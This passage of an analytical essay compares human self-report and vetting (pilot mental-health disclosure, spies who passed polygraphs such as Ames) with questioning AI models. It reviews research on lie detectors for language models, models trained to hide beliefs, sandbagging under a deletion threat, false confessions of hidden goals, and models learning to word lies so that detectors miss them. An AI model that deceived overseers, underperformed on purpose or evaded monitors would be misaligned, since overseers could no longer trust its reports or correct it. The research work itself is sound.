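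The change does not speed up the first decision, which a pilot who has so far kept quiet will worry about most. More staff may help, and the FAA had increased its medical officers from 52 to 78, according to a government report from May cited in *FAA Outlines Plans to Streamline Pilot Medical Certification* (Ryan, 2026).

The Senate unanimously passed two bills on 24 September 2026. Ryan (2026), in *Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill*, describes the main one, the John A. Hauser Mental Health in Aviation Act. It would give the FAA 18 months to update its medical rules, and two years to adopt the committee's applicable recommendations or explain to Congress why it had not. It would also authorize up to $15 million a year through fiscal 2028 to add examiners and reduce the backlog. The Aviation Medication Transparency Act would require the FAA to publish clear guidance on which medications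 pilots can take.

Neither bill became law with the Senate vote, because the House still had to act on both. The House had passed its own version of the first in September 2025, but the Senate changed it, and the House had not yet passed the second. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### When disclosure has to cost the job

An aviation regulator depends on pilots to report illnesses it cannot see, then grounds many of those who do. The examiner therefore learns little from a "no" on the form, as in the earlier example of a penalized admission. Security agencies have a similar problem, but they can forgive an applicant's old drug use, while a regulator would find it harder to overlook an illness that makes a pilot dangerous today.

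Some honest answers must stop a pilot from flying. Regulators cannot let a pilot with active psychosis carry passengers, even if the pilot discloses it, and the antidepressant programs exclude such pilots. A faster return to work would not have made the co-pilot fit to fly in March 2015. It might have encouraged him to come forward in December 2014, when he was complaining about his eyes and his sleep, but under the terms of his waiver, he would lose his medical certificate if he relapsed.

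When a pilot has to stop flying, airlines and insurers can reduce the loss of salary, help with training debts and offer a way back to work without putting passengers at risk. Regulators can also tell pilots in advance which conditions will ground them and for how long, so that someone with mild depression doesn't assume their career is over. Regulators should not promise that disclosure is always safe, because pilots would stop believing them once a colleague was permanently grounded.

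Better incentives still won't persuade a pilot who is too ill to weigh them, which is why the BEA questioned the use of self-reporting for psychosis at all. A narrow duty on doctors to report such cases seems worth the risk of driving some patients away, provided that the law defines the duty clearly and keeps ordinary depression and anxiety confidential. Under such a law, the doctor who referred the co-pilot to a psychiatric hospital on 10 March would have had to report him, but the same doctor's diagnosis of anxiety in February would have stayed confidential.

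## Finding out why vetting missed insiders who later spied or leaked

The Germanwings co-pilot honestly reported his depression in 2009, but nobody could learn from that report that he had relapsed five years later. Security agencies have the same difficulty with employees who are loyal when they get a clearance and later turn against their employer. After such an employee is caught, inspectors general and congressional committees often review what the employee told the agency, which checks the employee passed and what colleagues noticed.

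Vetting failed in four ways in the cases below. Some answers were true when given but later became false. Examiners believed lies, colleagues kept warnings to themselves, and investigators stopped looking because a suspect had passed a test.

### Five insiders

| Insider | Joined | Betrayal began | Vetting | What led to the arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames, CIA | 1962 | 1985 | Passed polygraphs in 1962, 1986 and 1991 | Bank records |
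| Robert Hanssen, FBI | 1976 | 1979 | One financial background investigation, no polygraph | Russian intelligence files |
| Ana Montes, Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | 1985 | Before she joined | Passed a polygraph in 1994 | FBI search for an unidentified Cuban agent |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard | 2019 | 2022 | Cleared for top-secret access in 2021 | Leaked documents that spread online |
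| Nathan Laatsch, DIA (alleged) | 2019 | 2025 | Cleared for top-secret access | A tip and an FBI sting |

Ames sold the Soviet Union the names of people who were secretly helping the CIA and FBI, and ten of them were executed. Hanssen sold American secrets to Moscow, and Montes, an analyst of Cuban affairs, spied for Cuba. Teixeira shared classified information with an online chat group. In May 2025 the FBI arrested Laatsch, a computer specialist who worked with the DIA's Insider Threat Division. Prosecutors alleged that he had offered classified information to a friendly foreign government.

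### Answers that were true at the time

When Ames took the CIA's entrance polygraph in 1962, at the age of 20, he admitted that he and a friend had drunkenly "borrowed" a delivery bicycle from a liquor store. He passed, and the background check found nothing against him, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). He first thought of spying more than 22 years later, when a divorce and mounting debts made him anxious about money, so even a perfect lie detector could not have found that intention when he was hired.

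Laatsch allegedly wrote in 2025 that he did not share the values of the current administration, which had taken office that January. He joined the DIA in 2019, so nothing he told the agency then could have covered his view of that administration.

The Defense Department's personnel security research center, PERSEREC, keeps a database of Americans who have spied, compiled mostly from public sources. Herbig and Wiskoff analyzed 150 cases from it in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (2002) and concluded that "very few people" apply for access intending to spy. At least three of the 150 (James Clark, Theresa Squillacote and Glenn Souther) were already spying when they applied for a clearance. Montes was too, but that edition of the database does not include her.

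These are minimum figures, since a spy can hide when he first thought of spying. But even if 10 of every 100 cleared spies had planned to spy when they applied, which is probably too high, an agency that used a perfect lie detector only on applicants would still miss the other 90.

Agencies would struggle to pick out people who are likely to turn later, because the known signs are too common. In the months before they tried to spy, 27 percent of the 150 had been through a personal crisis such as a divorce or a death in the family. Heuer, in *The Insider Espionage Threat*, describes such events as triggers that can push an already troubled person into betrayal, but notes that most people may go through something similar and hardly any become spies.

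### Lies that examiners believed

The Defense Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005) examined how Montes had escaped detection. She had reportedly learned in Cuba how to defeat a polygraph before she joined the DIA in 1985, and she passed the agency's test nine years later. Clark had been spying for ten years when he applied for a clearance in 1986. He concealed his long involvement in Communist groups and got the clearance, which the Army reaffirmed in 1992.

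Ames had no such training; his Soviet handlers told him to relax. In May 1986, a year after Ames began spying, a CIA examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had ever "pitched" him (asked him to work for it). The polygraph showed a strong reaction. Ames explained that his own job involved pitching Soviet officials, that a defector might have given the Soviets his name, and that he was worried about being pitched on his next posting, in Rome. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him.

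When the FBI reviewed the charts in 1993, it concluded that the CIA had never resolved the reaction. It also saw signs of deception in Ames's responses to questions about disclosing classified material. But the FBI was already investigating him, so its reading is weaker evidence than a reading by someone who did not know whose charts they were.

Several current and former examiners blamed the people who tested Ames for being too friendly. They thought this left him with no fear of being caught, so his body did not react as a liar's should. They may be right, although Ames remembered being "very anxious and tremendously worried" when he learned about the 1986 test. If the critics are right, a pass means little unless the examiner can tell whether the person was frightened enough, and the CIA's examiners evidently could not.

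### Warnings that colleagues kept to themselves

Many people saw that something was wrong with Ames. One of his supervisors in Rome recalled him being drunk about three times a week. A subordinate suspected that he was not reporting all his meetings with a Soviet official. She confirmed it in the office database but told no senior manager. A security officer raised his drinking and spending with the senior CIA officer in Rome. But Ames had let people believe his wife's family was rich, and nobody put the concerns in his file.

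Even written warnings did not always reach the people who needed them. In the 1970s the CIA's security office filed memos about two drunken incidents involving Aldrich Ames, apparently without telling his supervisors. When the CIA sent him for alcohol counseling in 1983, he denied having a problem, and the medical office did not ask the security office what it knew.

Hanssen was not especially careful either. He used an FBI telephone line and answering machine to communicate with his handlers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blind Mole Hunters* (2003). In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about unexplained cash in Hanssen's home, but the bureau did not follow up. Hanssen kept spying, with interruptions, until two months before he had to retire, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003).

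Some colleagues in Teixeira's unit deliberately withheld what they knew. Members of the unit knew of up to four incidents of questionable behavior, according to the Air Force investigation described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. A smaller group knew more but did not report all of it because they feared that security officials would overreact. Three of them understood that they had a duty to report him, according to Task & Purpose. The Air Force later disciplined 15 people.

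Like pilots who hide depression, coworkers fear that a report could end a career, so they will want to be very sure before making one. In a national poll that Herbig and Wiskoff cite, respondents split evenly between reporting a coworker's security violation at once and first giving the person a chance to improve.

Supervisors can also ignore a warning from the employee himself. Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant in Berlin, was deeply unhappy and told his superiors, "You need to take my clearance." This was an unusually clear self-report, and it went against his own interests. But he would have been hard to replace, so they recommended counseling and left him in the job. He spied for East Germany for years.

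Coworkers' reports do sometimes help catch spies. Michael Allen, a Navy clerk in the Philippines, was caught after colleagues reported his heavy photocopying and free spending. Ames's colleagues also eventually provided a good tip.

### How a passed test stopped an inquiry

In November 1989 a CIA employee who knew Ames well, and knew that his wife's family was not wealthy, reported that Ames seemed to be living beyond his means. An investigator found that Ames had bought a $540,000 house with no record of a mortgage and had made three large cash transactions. The investigator then left for a two-month training course. Nobody took over the case, and when he came back he worked on other leads.

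By late 1990 the team wanted a new background investigation of Ames and another polygraph. They waited for the routine test due in 1991 so that he would not become suspicious. The background investigation was thorough. Coworkers described his spending, and one said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then took the remark back. The security officer who assessed the results saw no sign of espionage.

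The polygraph examiner did not have these results, because they reached the security office on the day of the test. The examiner asked Ames whether he was concealing financial difficulties, and he could truthfully say no because he was hiding wealth. He showed signs of deception when asked about contacts with foreigners, and the examiner stopped after several hours. Four days later, a different examiner repeated the test and passed him.

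The first examiner doubted that Ames was a spy, but noted in the file that his unexplained money made this less certain. The investigators were more easily satisfied and suspended the inquiry that fall. They thought the background report and the polygraph gave Ames "a clean bill of health," and a thinly sourced report from Bogotá suggested that his in-laws really were well off. Nobody ever asked Ames where the money came from, though he had prepared a notarized letter saying that the house was a gift from his mother-in-law.

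A passed polygraph should not have reassured them so much. Suppose they had put the chance that Ames was a spy at 20 percent before the test. At the threshold that catches most spies in the National Research Council's example, 20 percent of spies and 84 percent of loyal employees pass. The chance that he was a spy after passing would be

(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.84) ≈ 6 percent

That is still about 56 times the rate among all employees in the Council's example. At the more lenient threshold, the chance would fall only to about 17 percent.

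A joint CIA and FBI team re-examined Aldrich Ames's finances in 1992. His credit card bills reached $30,000 a month, and many of his bank deposits matched the dates of his meetings with a Soviet embassy official. The FBI arrested him in February 1994. The CIA could have requested the bank records much earlier, but its security officials said they had not known they had the legal authority.

Hanssen never took a polygraph in his 25-year FBI career, CBS News reported, so the test could not have misled the bureau about him. After his arrest, the FBI began requiring polygraphs for employees with access to sensitive national security information. Polygraphs give the bureau another chance to catch a spy, though Ames and Montes both passed theirs.

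### Continuous vetting

Herbig and Wiskoff recommended that agencies shift some of their effort from new applicants to people who already had access. The government has since moved that way with continuous vetting, part of an overhaul called Trusted Workforce 2.0. Computers check criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records at any time while a person holds a clearance, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*. When a check produces an alert, DCSA decides whether it is valid and worth investigating. The agency may then help the employee deal with the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance. In February 2026, DCSA began extending Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new arrests, to more contractors.

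Defense One reported that by December 2024 the government had enrolled about four million people who held national security positions. According to ExecutiveGov, about 948,000 people working in industry are now enrolled, roughly a quarter of the total. The government plans to enroll staff who work in low-risk jobs during fiscal 2027.

*Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an analysis on a job board for people with clearances, gives about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. At that rate, four million people would generate about 45,000 alerts every three months. Nearly all would concern debts, arrests and other ordinary troubles of people who are not spies.

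A better measure of the system's value is how many alerts contain information new to the government. The official *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* includes the number and percentage of alerts with information that officials had not already learned from the employee or anyone else. This is close to measuring incremental validity, although a new fact about an employee may have no bearing on security.

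Faster checks should find some problems years earlier than a reinvestigation every five years would. But they can find only what somebody has recorded. Ames often kept his cash deposits below $10,000 to avoid bank reporting rules, and a routine credit check in 1990 turned up nothing unusual. Many recent spies had no sudden wealth to find. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) reports that of the 67 people in the PERSEREC database who began spying or leaking between 1990 and 2015, 68 percent received no payment. Bank and court records would not have shown Teixeira looking up intelligence he did not need for his job, though monitoring his computer could have.

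The new system may also leave agencies with less information from coworkers. DCSA stopped taking requests for periodic reinvestigations in June 2026, and contractors now update a questionnaire every five years instead. The 1991 reinvestigation of Ames was useful mainly because investigators talked to his coworkers. Such interviews may now take place only after an alert or a worrying answer.

Checking people more often could push a few of them into spying. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer with heavy debts, feared that his coming reinvestigation would cost him his clearance and job, so he tried to sell secrets to the Soviets. Edward Lee Howard made damaging admissions in a CIA polygraph in 1983 and was abruptly fired. In revenge, he betrayed several Moscow operations he already knew about. Removing Howard may well have been right, but an agency that fires someone who knows secrets still has to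 consider whether that person will reveal them.

DCSA's new computer system for vetting is late and is not due to be finished until fiscal 2027. According to the job-board analysis, it will cost another $2.2 billion. Contractors complain that unresolved alerts have kept some employees from moving to new jobs, and DCSA has had trouble reaching some of the people who triggered them.

### The people these studies leave out

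Of the 150 spies Herbig and Wiskoff studied, 80 percent had shown at least one of the warning signs in the government's clearance guidelines. For example, 39 percent had debts that made them willing to sell information, and 27 percent drank too much. The study had no comparison group of loyal employees, so these figures cannot show how dangerous such behavior is.

Suppose 20 of two million cleared people are spies, and 16 of those 20 show a warning sign. If 20 percent of loyal employees also show one, about 400,000 people show a sign, and only 1 in 25,000 of them is a spy.

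The hunt for Ames showed how hard it is to pick a spy out of such a crowd. In 1988 the CIA investigated another employee who had access to some of the betrayed operations, had trouble with polygraphs and was spending far more than a CIA salary. The money turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance, though a similar explanation was false in Ames's case. The inquiry took a year and diverted the only investigator working on the losses. In a related case, an investigator narrowed 90 employees to ten suspects but complained that there were "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out.

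The database also leaves out spies who were never caught and those whose cases remain secret. If careful spies are less likely to be caught, the known spies will seem more reckless than spies in general. Changes over time can be misleading too. The number of public cases tripled in the 1980s, partly because the government had become more willing to prosecute and new laws made trials easier.

No one can count the people whom vetting has deterred, either. Ames later said that he might not have started spying in 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph the next year. This is weak evidence, because it is a convicted spy's account of what he might have done. But if the same is true of others, polygraphs prevent some betrayals that studies of caught spies can't detect.

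Researchers could learn more by looking for the same warning signs in a random sample of cleared employees. The CIA partly did this after Ames's arrest when it surveyed 1,790 randomly chosen employees for comparison, according to *Psychology of Espionage*, which also describes interviews with more than 40 spies. But the employees had more reason than imprisoned spies to hide drinking or debt, because they may have worried that admitting to either would lose them their clearance.

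## Questioning an AI model that can be copied and reset

By the time of his 1991 polygraph, Aldrich Ames had already taken two others and knew roughly what to expect. Developers can question an AI model without teaching it anything, because they can erase the conversation and start again. They can also question thousands of copies at once. Nobody can do either with a person, but developers can easily overestimate what the extra answers are worth.

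### How a conversation is replayed

A language model is a program that continues text. Its answers depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and on the text of the conversation so far. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. None of this changes the weights, so anyone who has saved the text can restore the conversation exactly as it was at a given point and continue with the same question or a different one.

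The second run may go differently, because the software usually picks words partly at random. The model normally retains nothing from a discarded run unless someone saves notes from it where the model can read them, or uses the transcript in later training. Copies of a model share the same weights and differ only in the text they receive.

### What the interviewer gains

Answering one question about a theft changes how a person hears the next. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem with AI models. They asked 48 yes-or-no questions after each suspected lie and reset the conversation to that point before each one, so no answer could affect the next.

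Interviewers can also rerun a conversation with a single fact changed. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, used a simulation in which a model has traded shares on a secret tip and must report to a manager, who already knows about the tip in only one of two versions. When she did not know, the preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in one model and 13 points higher in another. This suggests the concealment depended partly on whether it could mislead her. The effect also depended heavily on wording, and fell to 8 points and 1 point when the question was phrased negatively.

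Repetition can uncover rare answers. If a model admits something in 1 run out of 1,000, a single conversation will almost certainly miss it, but 3,000 runs have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one admission (1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95). Repetition can also show that a false answer was a fluke. Shkolnikov showed models a log and then asked them simple questions about it. When the software could pick the false answer, it did so about one time in five, sometimes even when the model had assigned the true answer a higher probability.

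Perhaps the most useful gain is that researchers can make a model produce known lies on request. Pacchiardi and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model gave the right answer when asked normally. They instructed GPT-3.5 to lie or to be honest, and collected 1,280 lies and 1,280 truthful answers. They then trained a simple statistical classifier to separate the two, using only the model's answers to the 48 follow-up questions. Some of these questions were about lying, some were factual, and others were nonsense, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?"

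The classifier was almost perfect on new factual questions. On the accuracy index from the polygraph studies, where guessing scores .5, it scored .76 when the model played people with a reason to lie, such as a pet-store salesperson with unhealthy dogs to sell. It scored only .42 when the model was agreeing with a user's mistaken suggestion. Using the probabilities of yes and no instead of the answers raised that to .74. Asking GPT-3.5 "Did you just lie?" was useless, because it never admitted lying.

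Instructed lies have the same weakness as the mock crimes in polygraph research, because a model told to lie may behave differently from one that lies for some other reason. The classifier's score also closely tracked how likely the model was to lie again, so the classifier could miss a model that lied once and then answered everything else truthfully.

### Why a hundred copies are not a hundred witnesses

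If 100 strangers independently describe the same car, their mistakes tend to cancel out. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an investigator averages the answers of *n* copies, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *r*. The average is then as precise as one from this number of independent witnesses:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 100 copies and a correlation of .9, that is 100 / 90.1, or about 1.1 witnesses. A million copies would also count as about 1.1, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*. Even with a correlation of .5, 100 copies would count as about two.

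The .9 is an assumption, but a high figure is plausible for questions about the model itself. If training has left a model with an inaccurate representation of its own goals, every copy shares it, and their answers differ only through the random choice of words. Asking 10,000 times can therefore measure very precisely how often the answer is yes, but it doesn't make a yes more likely to be true.

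Using another company's model may help less than hoped, because developers train their models on much of the same text. The research group EleutherAI compared a Gemma model and a smaller Qwen model on trivia questions. When one could not answer a question, the other couldn't either about 96 percent of the time, although the overall failure rate was only about 23 percent.

### Answers that did not exist until someone asked

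If a person agrees to pick a secret number and says "done," the interviewer can reasonably assume the person has picked one. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) made much the same assumption about AI models in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. They asked models to secretly choose one of ten targets and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the copy which target it had chosen. When the targets were numbers, GPT-4o's answer changed on 43 percent of turns. Most models changed their answer at least once in every game, and Luo and colleagues concluded that the models' hidden goals were drifting.

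Shkolnikov offers a simpler explanation, that the model never made a choice to drift from. In this version of the game, the model receives ten numbered options and instructions to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE." The text up to that point is identical in every run, so the model's state is identical too. If one copy later says it chose 3 and another says 8, the difference must have arisen after the supposed choice.

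The models' later answers were spread across the ten options. When the text instead stated that the model's secret choice was number 8, the model gave that option about 99.9 percent of the probability, and the apparent drift almost disappeared. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice "deferred commitment."

The argument does not show that models have no lasting goals. If training had built a goal into the weights, it would be present in every run before anyone asked about it. A model can also make a real choice by writing it down in its reasoning, provided the software keeps that reasoning for later turns. But the experiment is a good reason to distrust answers to "Why did you do that?", because the models' explanations supported whichever option the software had picked at random. A model also has little basis for saying whether it has ever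 misled a user, since it normally has no memory of its other conversations.

The conversation can also change what a model appears to believe. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier to tell true answers from false ones using a model's internal activity. They replayed a conversation about whether an AI model is conscious. The classifier's readings stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but reversed for questions about the model's consciousness, even though a different model had taken part in the original conversation. An interviewer who starts a new conversation and one who restores a long one may therefore get opposite readings from the same weights, and it is not obvious which to believe.

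### Models that confess to things they did not do

An ordinary AI model may confess to hidden goals it doesn't have. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute put three sets of questions to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which nobody had given a secret objective or trained to hide anything. It still confessed on 4 of 22 questions about its objectives (18 percent), 3 of 11 about deliberately doing badly on tests (27 percent), and between 17.5 and 20 percent of the questions about each of four other hidden behaviors.

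Unlike the students who confessed to pressing the ALT key, Llama had only been asked, not accused. If 5 percent of models had a hidden goal and all of them admitted it, while 20 percent of the other models falsely confessed, only about 21 percent of confessions would be true.

A version of Llama that did have a hidden objective was no more reliable in its self-reports. Researchers had trained it to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. It answered yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked if it had a "secret objective." It then falsely answered yes when asked if it had a secret objective to take over the world.

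Newer models do much better. Two Qwen models falsely confessed on at most 2.5 percent of the questions about each of the four hidden behaviors, and three models from Google and OpenAI made no false confessions on the 11 questions about tests. Llama's failures still matter because researchers have built many of their test cases for lie detection on it. When a detector seems to miss a lie, the model may have made an error rather than lied.

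### Lie detectors on models trained to lie

To test a lie detector, researchers need a model that believes the opposite of what it says. Training a model to say that the sky is green isn't enough, because the model may have come to believe it or learned to say it as a reflex.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 "model organisms," models with a deliberate, known flaw. Each wrote out its hidden belief in its reasoning and denied it in its answer. One believed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When it translated "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb, which suggests the belief was more than a memorized line. On new questions where gender was relevant, the better of the two sets of gender models acted on the belief 78 percent of the time.

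The table shows the balanced accuracy of three detectors that did not read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and guessing gives .50.

| Detector | What it uses | Models instructed to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Internal activity while the model answers | .85 | .52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Internal activity when the model answers "did you lie?" | .81 | .65 |
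| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of yes and no on 50 follow-up questions | .85 | .50 |

The third method, a version of the one Pacchiardi and colleagues invented, did no better than guessing on the trained models. A detector with a balanced accuracy of .65 might flag 40 percent of lies and clear 90 percent of honest answers. If 5 percent of a model's answers were lies, only about 17 percent of the answers the detector flagged would be lies.

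Training was only part of the reason for the fall. When Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model written instructions to hide the user's gender, the first and third detectors still performed at about chance, so they were probably unsuited to this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored .85 on the same instructed lies, so training seems to have caused its fall.

A fourth detector, an AI judge that read the models' reasoning as well as their answers, reached .82 on the trained models. But the researchers had discarded any run in which the reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief, which favored the judge. A model that kept its belief out of its written reasoning would be much harder for the judge to catch.

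The results on instructed lies were somewhat more encouraging, since all four detectors tended to work better on the more capable of the 31 models. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors may be useful alongside other methods but cannot justify, for example, being 95 percent sure that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. That seems right, and if anything generous to the detectors, since nobody had trained these models to evade them.

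### Detectors that learn one kind of lie

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study on Anthropic's research blog, suggests why detectors fail on unfamiliar lies. The researchers asked models neutral questions to learn what they believed, then put them under pressure to say something else. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings and used some of them to fine-tune Gemma models (train them further) to recognize their own lies. The accuracy index rose from .60 to .95 for the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only .70 to .75 for other kinds. For example, training on false statements of fact did little to help a detector recognize lies told in role-play.

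Asking "did you lie?" worked far better in a large model than it had in GPT-3.5. Qwen3-235B scored .98 to .99 with simple questions like this, while small models were near chance. Models of every size did better when asked whether "the assistant" in a transcript had lied than when asked whether they themselves had, much as acquaintances judge a person more accurately than the person does. One possible reason is that a model playing a role avoids breaking character. Another is that a model has no access to the cause of its own answer and can judge only from the transcript, as anyone else would.

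The labels in this study were themselves uncertain. When another AI model reviewed them with fuller information, about a quarter of them changed.

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best detector in a contest run by Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric. One team, EleutherAI, used a small trusted model to check each transcript for false claims. This method scored .926 on the accuracy index without using evidence from inside the suspect model, and adding that evidence raised the score only to .945. A team called SAIN overtook EleutherAI on the last day with scores of about .95 and .97. A baseline that relied on a model's self-evaluation scored .51.

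These scores are impressive, but many of the lies were false statements of fact, such as that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country, which a judge can catch by knowing some geography. EleutherAI demonstrated the point with 120 trivia questions, half of which the suspect model could answer. The suspect always replied with the same sentence, saying that it didn't know. Three judge models still separated the lies from the truths with scores of .66 to .76, apparently by working out which questions a model like themselves could answer. A judge can't rely on this kind of knowledge when another model denies having a hidden goal.

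Detectors based on internal activity could also fail badly outside the setting they came from. EleutherAI tested five of them after the contest, and each gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies on at least one set of examples.

### Penalties, and training against a detector

The penalties, threats of detection, records and norms that back up human self-reports have at best partial counterparts for AI models.

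Penalties work on a clearance applicant who expects to need a job next year, but a model in a discarded run has no future in which to be penalized and will not remember the threat in its next conversation. Threats in the text can still change its answers, but may not make them more honest. In one scenario, Hopkins and colleagues told a chess-playing model in its instructions that it would be shut down and its weights deleted if it played too well. Across the scenarios that gave models a reason to hide their abilities, every model lied more than 76 percent of the time.

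The nearest equivalent to punishment is training, which makes penalized behavior rarer whether or not the model fears anything. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector helps to decide the penalties. In their setup, a truthful answer earned 1 point, a lie that the detector missed earned 2, and a lie that it caught lost 1. If the detector catches a lie with probability *q*, the average reward for lying is

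2(1 − *q*) − *q* = 2 − 3*q*

With these figures, lying has a higher expected reward than honesty only if *q* is below one third. Yet when the model could try out its own answers during training, it learned to lie more than 85 percent of the time, even with detectors that caught well over half of the original lies. The calculation assumes that the model lies at random, but the model learned to word its lies in ways that the detectors missed.

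Models trained with better detectors lied less. One trained with a detector that caught 95 percent of lies ended up lying 8 percent of the time, while one trained with a detector that caught 57 percent ended up lying 93 percent of the time. Strongly penalizing the model for moving away from its original, mostly honest behavior also reduced lying. A training method that used only ready-made answers, so that the model could not experiment, kept lies below 25 percent at realistic levels of detection.

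Training against a lie detector can produce either honesty or evasion, and a developer who looks only at the detector's results may not be able to tell which. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor that isn't used in training. Their experiments used small models and one artificial set of conversations, so the exact thresholds probably won't carry over to larger models.

### Telling a model that it is being watched

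A developer could also try a version of the bogus pipeline on a model, but the little evidence available is discouraging. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions containing a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning 20.7 percent of the time, and 21.8 percent of the time when the instructions added that researchers were monitoring the reasoning. That difference could easily be due to chance.

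This was a weak version of the procedure, because the notice did not claim that anyone could detect an omission. In the smoking studies, a spoken explanation of the test alone also had almost no effect. Stronger wordings raised the models' disclosure by at most 6.3 points.

Asking directly had a much larger effect, with 99.4 percent of responses to a follow-up question acknowledging the hint. Mehta takes this as evidence that the models had noticed the hints all along and left them out. But the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could have found it by rereading the text when asked. Here too, the later answer can't establish whether the model had noticed the hint earlier.

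Instructing models in advance to report any hints raised disclosure to 100 percent, but the models also reported hints in 68.2 percent of cases where there were none. The true false alarm rate may be lower, because the software searched for words such as "hint" and might have counted statements that there was no hint. The instruction also made the models less accurate and more likely to follow the hints.

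Being watched can also affect the style of a model's answers. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates among copies of GPT-5.2. Over the course of a debate, the variety of the copies' vocabulary rose by about 24 to 25 percent when the instructions said that they were being monitored and evaluated, and by 18 percent when the instructions described university researchers as a passive audience. This is a change in style rather than honesty, but it shows that a model may answer an obvious test somewhat differently from how it answers an ordinary user.

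### Checking against records

Checking self-reports against outside records is the method that carries over best to AI models, at least for past conduct. A developer can keep a complete log of what a model wrote and which files it opened, which is more than police usually have on a suspect. Developers can also check a model's claims about its training against the training data. If a model says that it never deleted a file and the log shows that it did, the developer can tell that the claim is false without a lie detector.

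Logs are much less help with goals and dispositions. A developer can put thousands of copies of a model in a tempting situation and count how many misbehave, which no parole board could do with a prisoner. The count is good evidence of how the model behaves in that situation, but a model that recognizes the test may act differently elsewhere.

### Norms from honest and lying models

Psychologists can interpret a score on a malingering test because they know how genuine patients and fakers tend to score. Researchers can easily create AI fakers by instructing models to lie, but they lack a group of models that have developed hidden goals on their own and are known to be lying about them.

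In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why such a group is hard to assemble. A false answer may be a reflex, like that of a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may have learned that whining opens doors, without having any idea what its owner believes. A model asked to play a dishonest character may be acting rather than trying to fool anyone. Instructions can also change what a model believes, in which case its false answer is sincere.

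Experiments can help distinguish these cases. Smith and colleagues suggest changing what the model believes about its situation and watching whether its behavior changes to match, much like checking whether the dog keeps whining at an owner who is no longer fooled. Replay makes such experiments easy to run.

A harder problem is that researchers can confirm a hidden belief only if they can find some evidence of it. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that they can therefore study only models whose lies are detectable in at least one setting. Their reference group leaves out the models that lie best, just as the espionage database leaves out spies who were never caught.

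A large number of examples can also be misleading. The norms for a questionnaire like the MMPI come from many different people, but a thousand transcripts from one model are closer to a thousand interviews with the same person. Even the 13 models that Cooney and colleagues trained all came from two closely related versions of Qwen.

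## Deciding whether an alignment assessment still holds after a model is retrained

An agency that vets an applicant assumes that the person will be much the same a year later. People usually change slowly, and continuous vetting gives the agency a chance to notice. But a developer can change an AI model's weights by fine-tuning it in an afternoon, and keep offering it under the same name. Any earlier alignment assessment, meaning an investigation of whether the model has the goals and dispositions its developer intended, was done on the model with its old weights, so the developer has to decide how much of the assessment still applies.

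### Passing the tests, then failing after one update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, asked whether testing a model before an update can show that it will still behave well afterwards. They begin with a list of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a question and an answer that the model should never give to it. A model is aligned in their first sense if it gives none of the forbidden answers. It is aligned in the second, stronger sense if it would still give none of them after one training step on a particular set of examples, however large the step. (A training step adjusts the weights to make the examples' answers more likely.)

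Under mild technical conditions, a model can provably be aligned before an update and not after it, whatever is on the list and whatever examples the developer trains on. Black-box evaluation, which uses only a model's answers, also provably cannot certify alignment after an update, even with unlimited questions.

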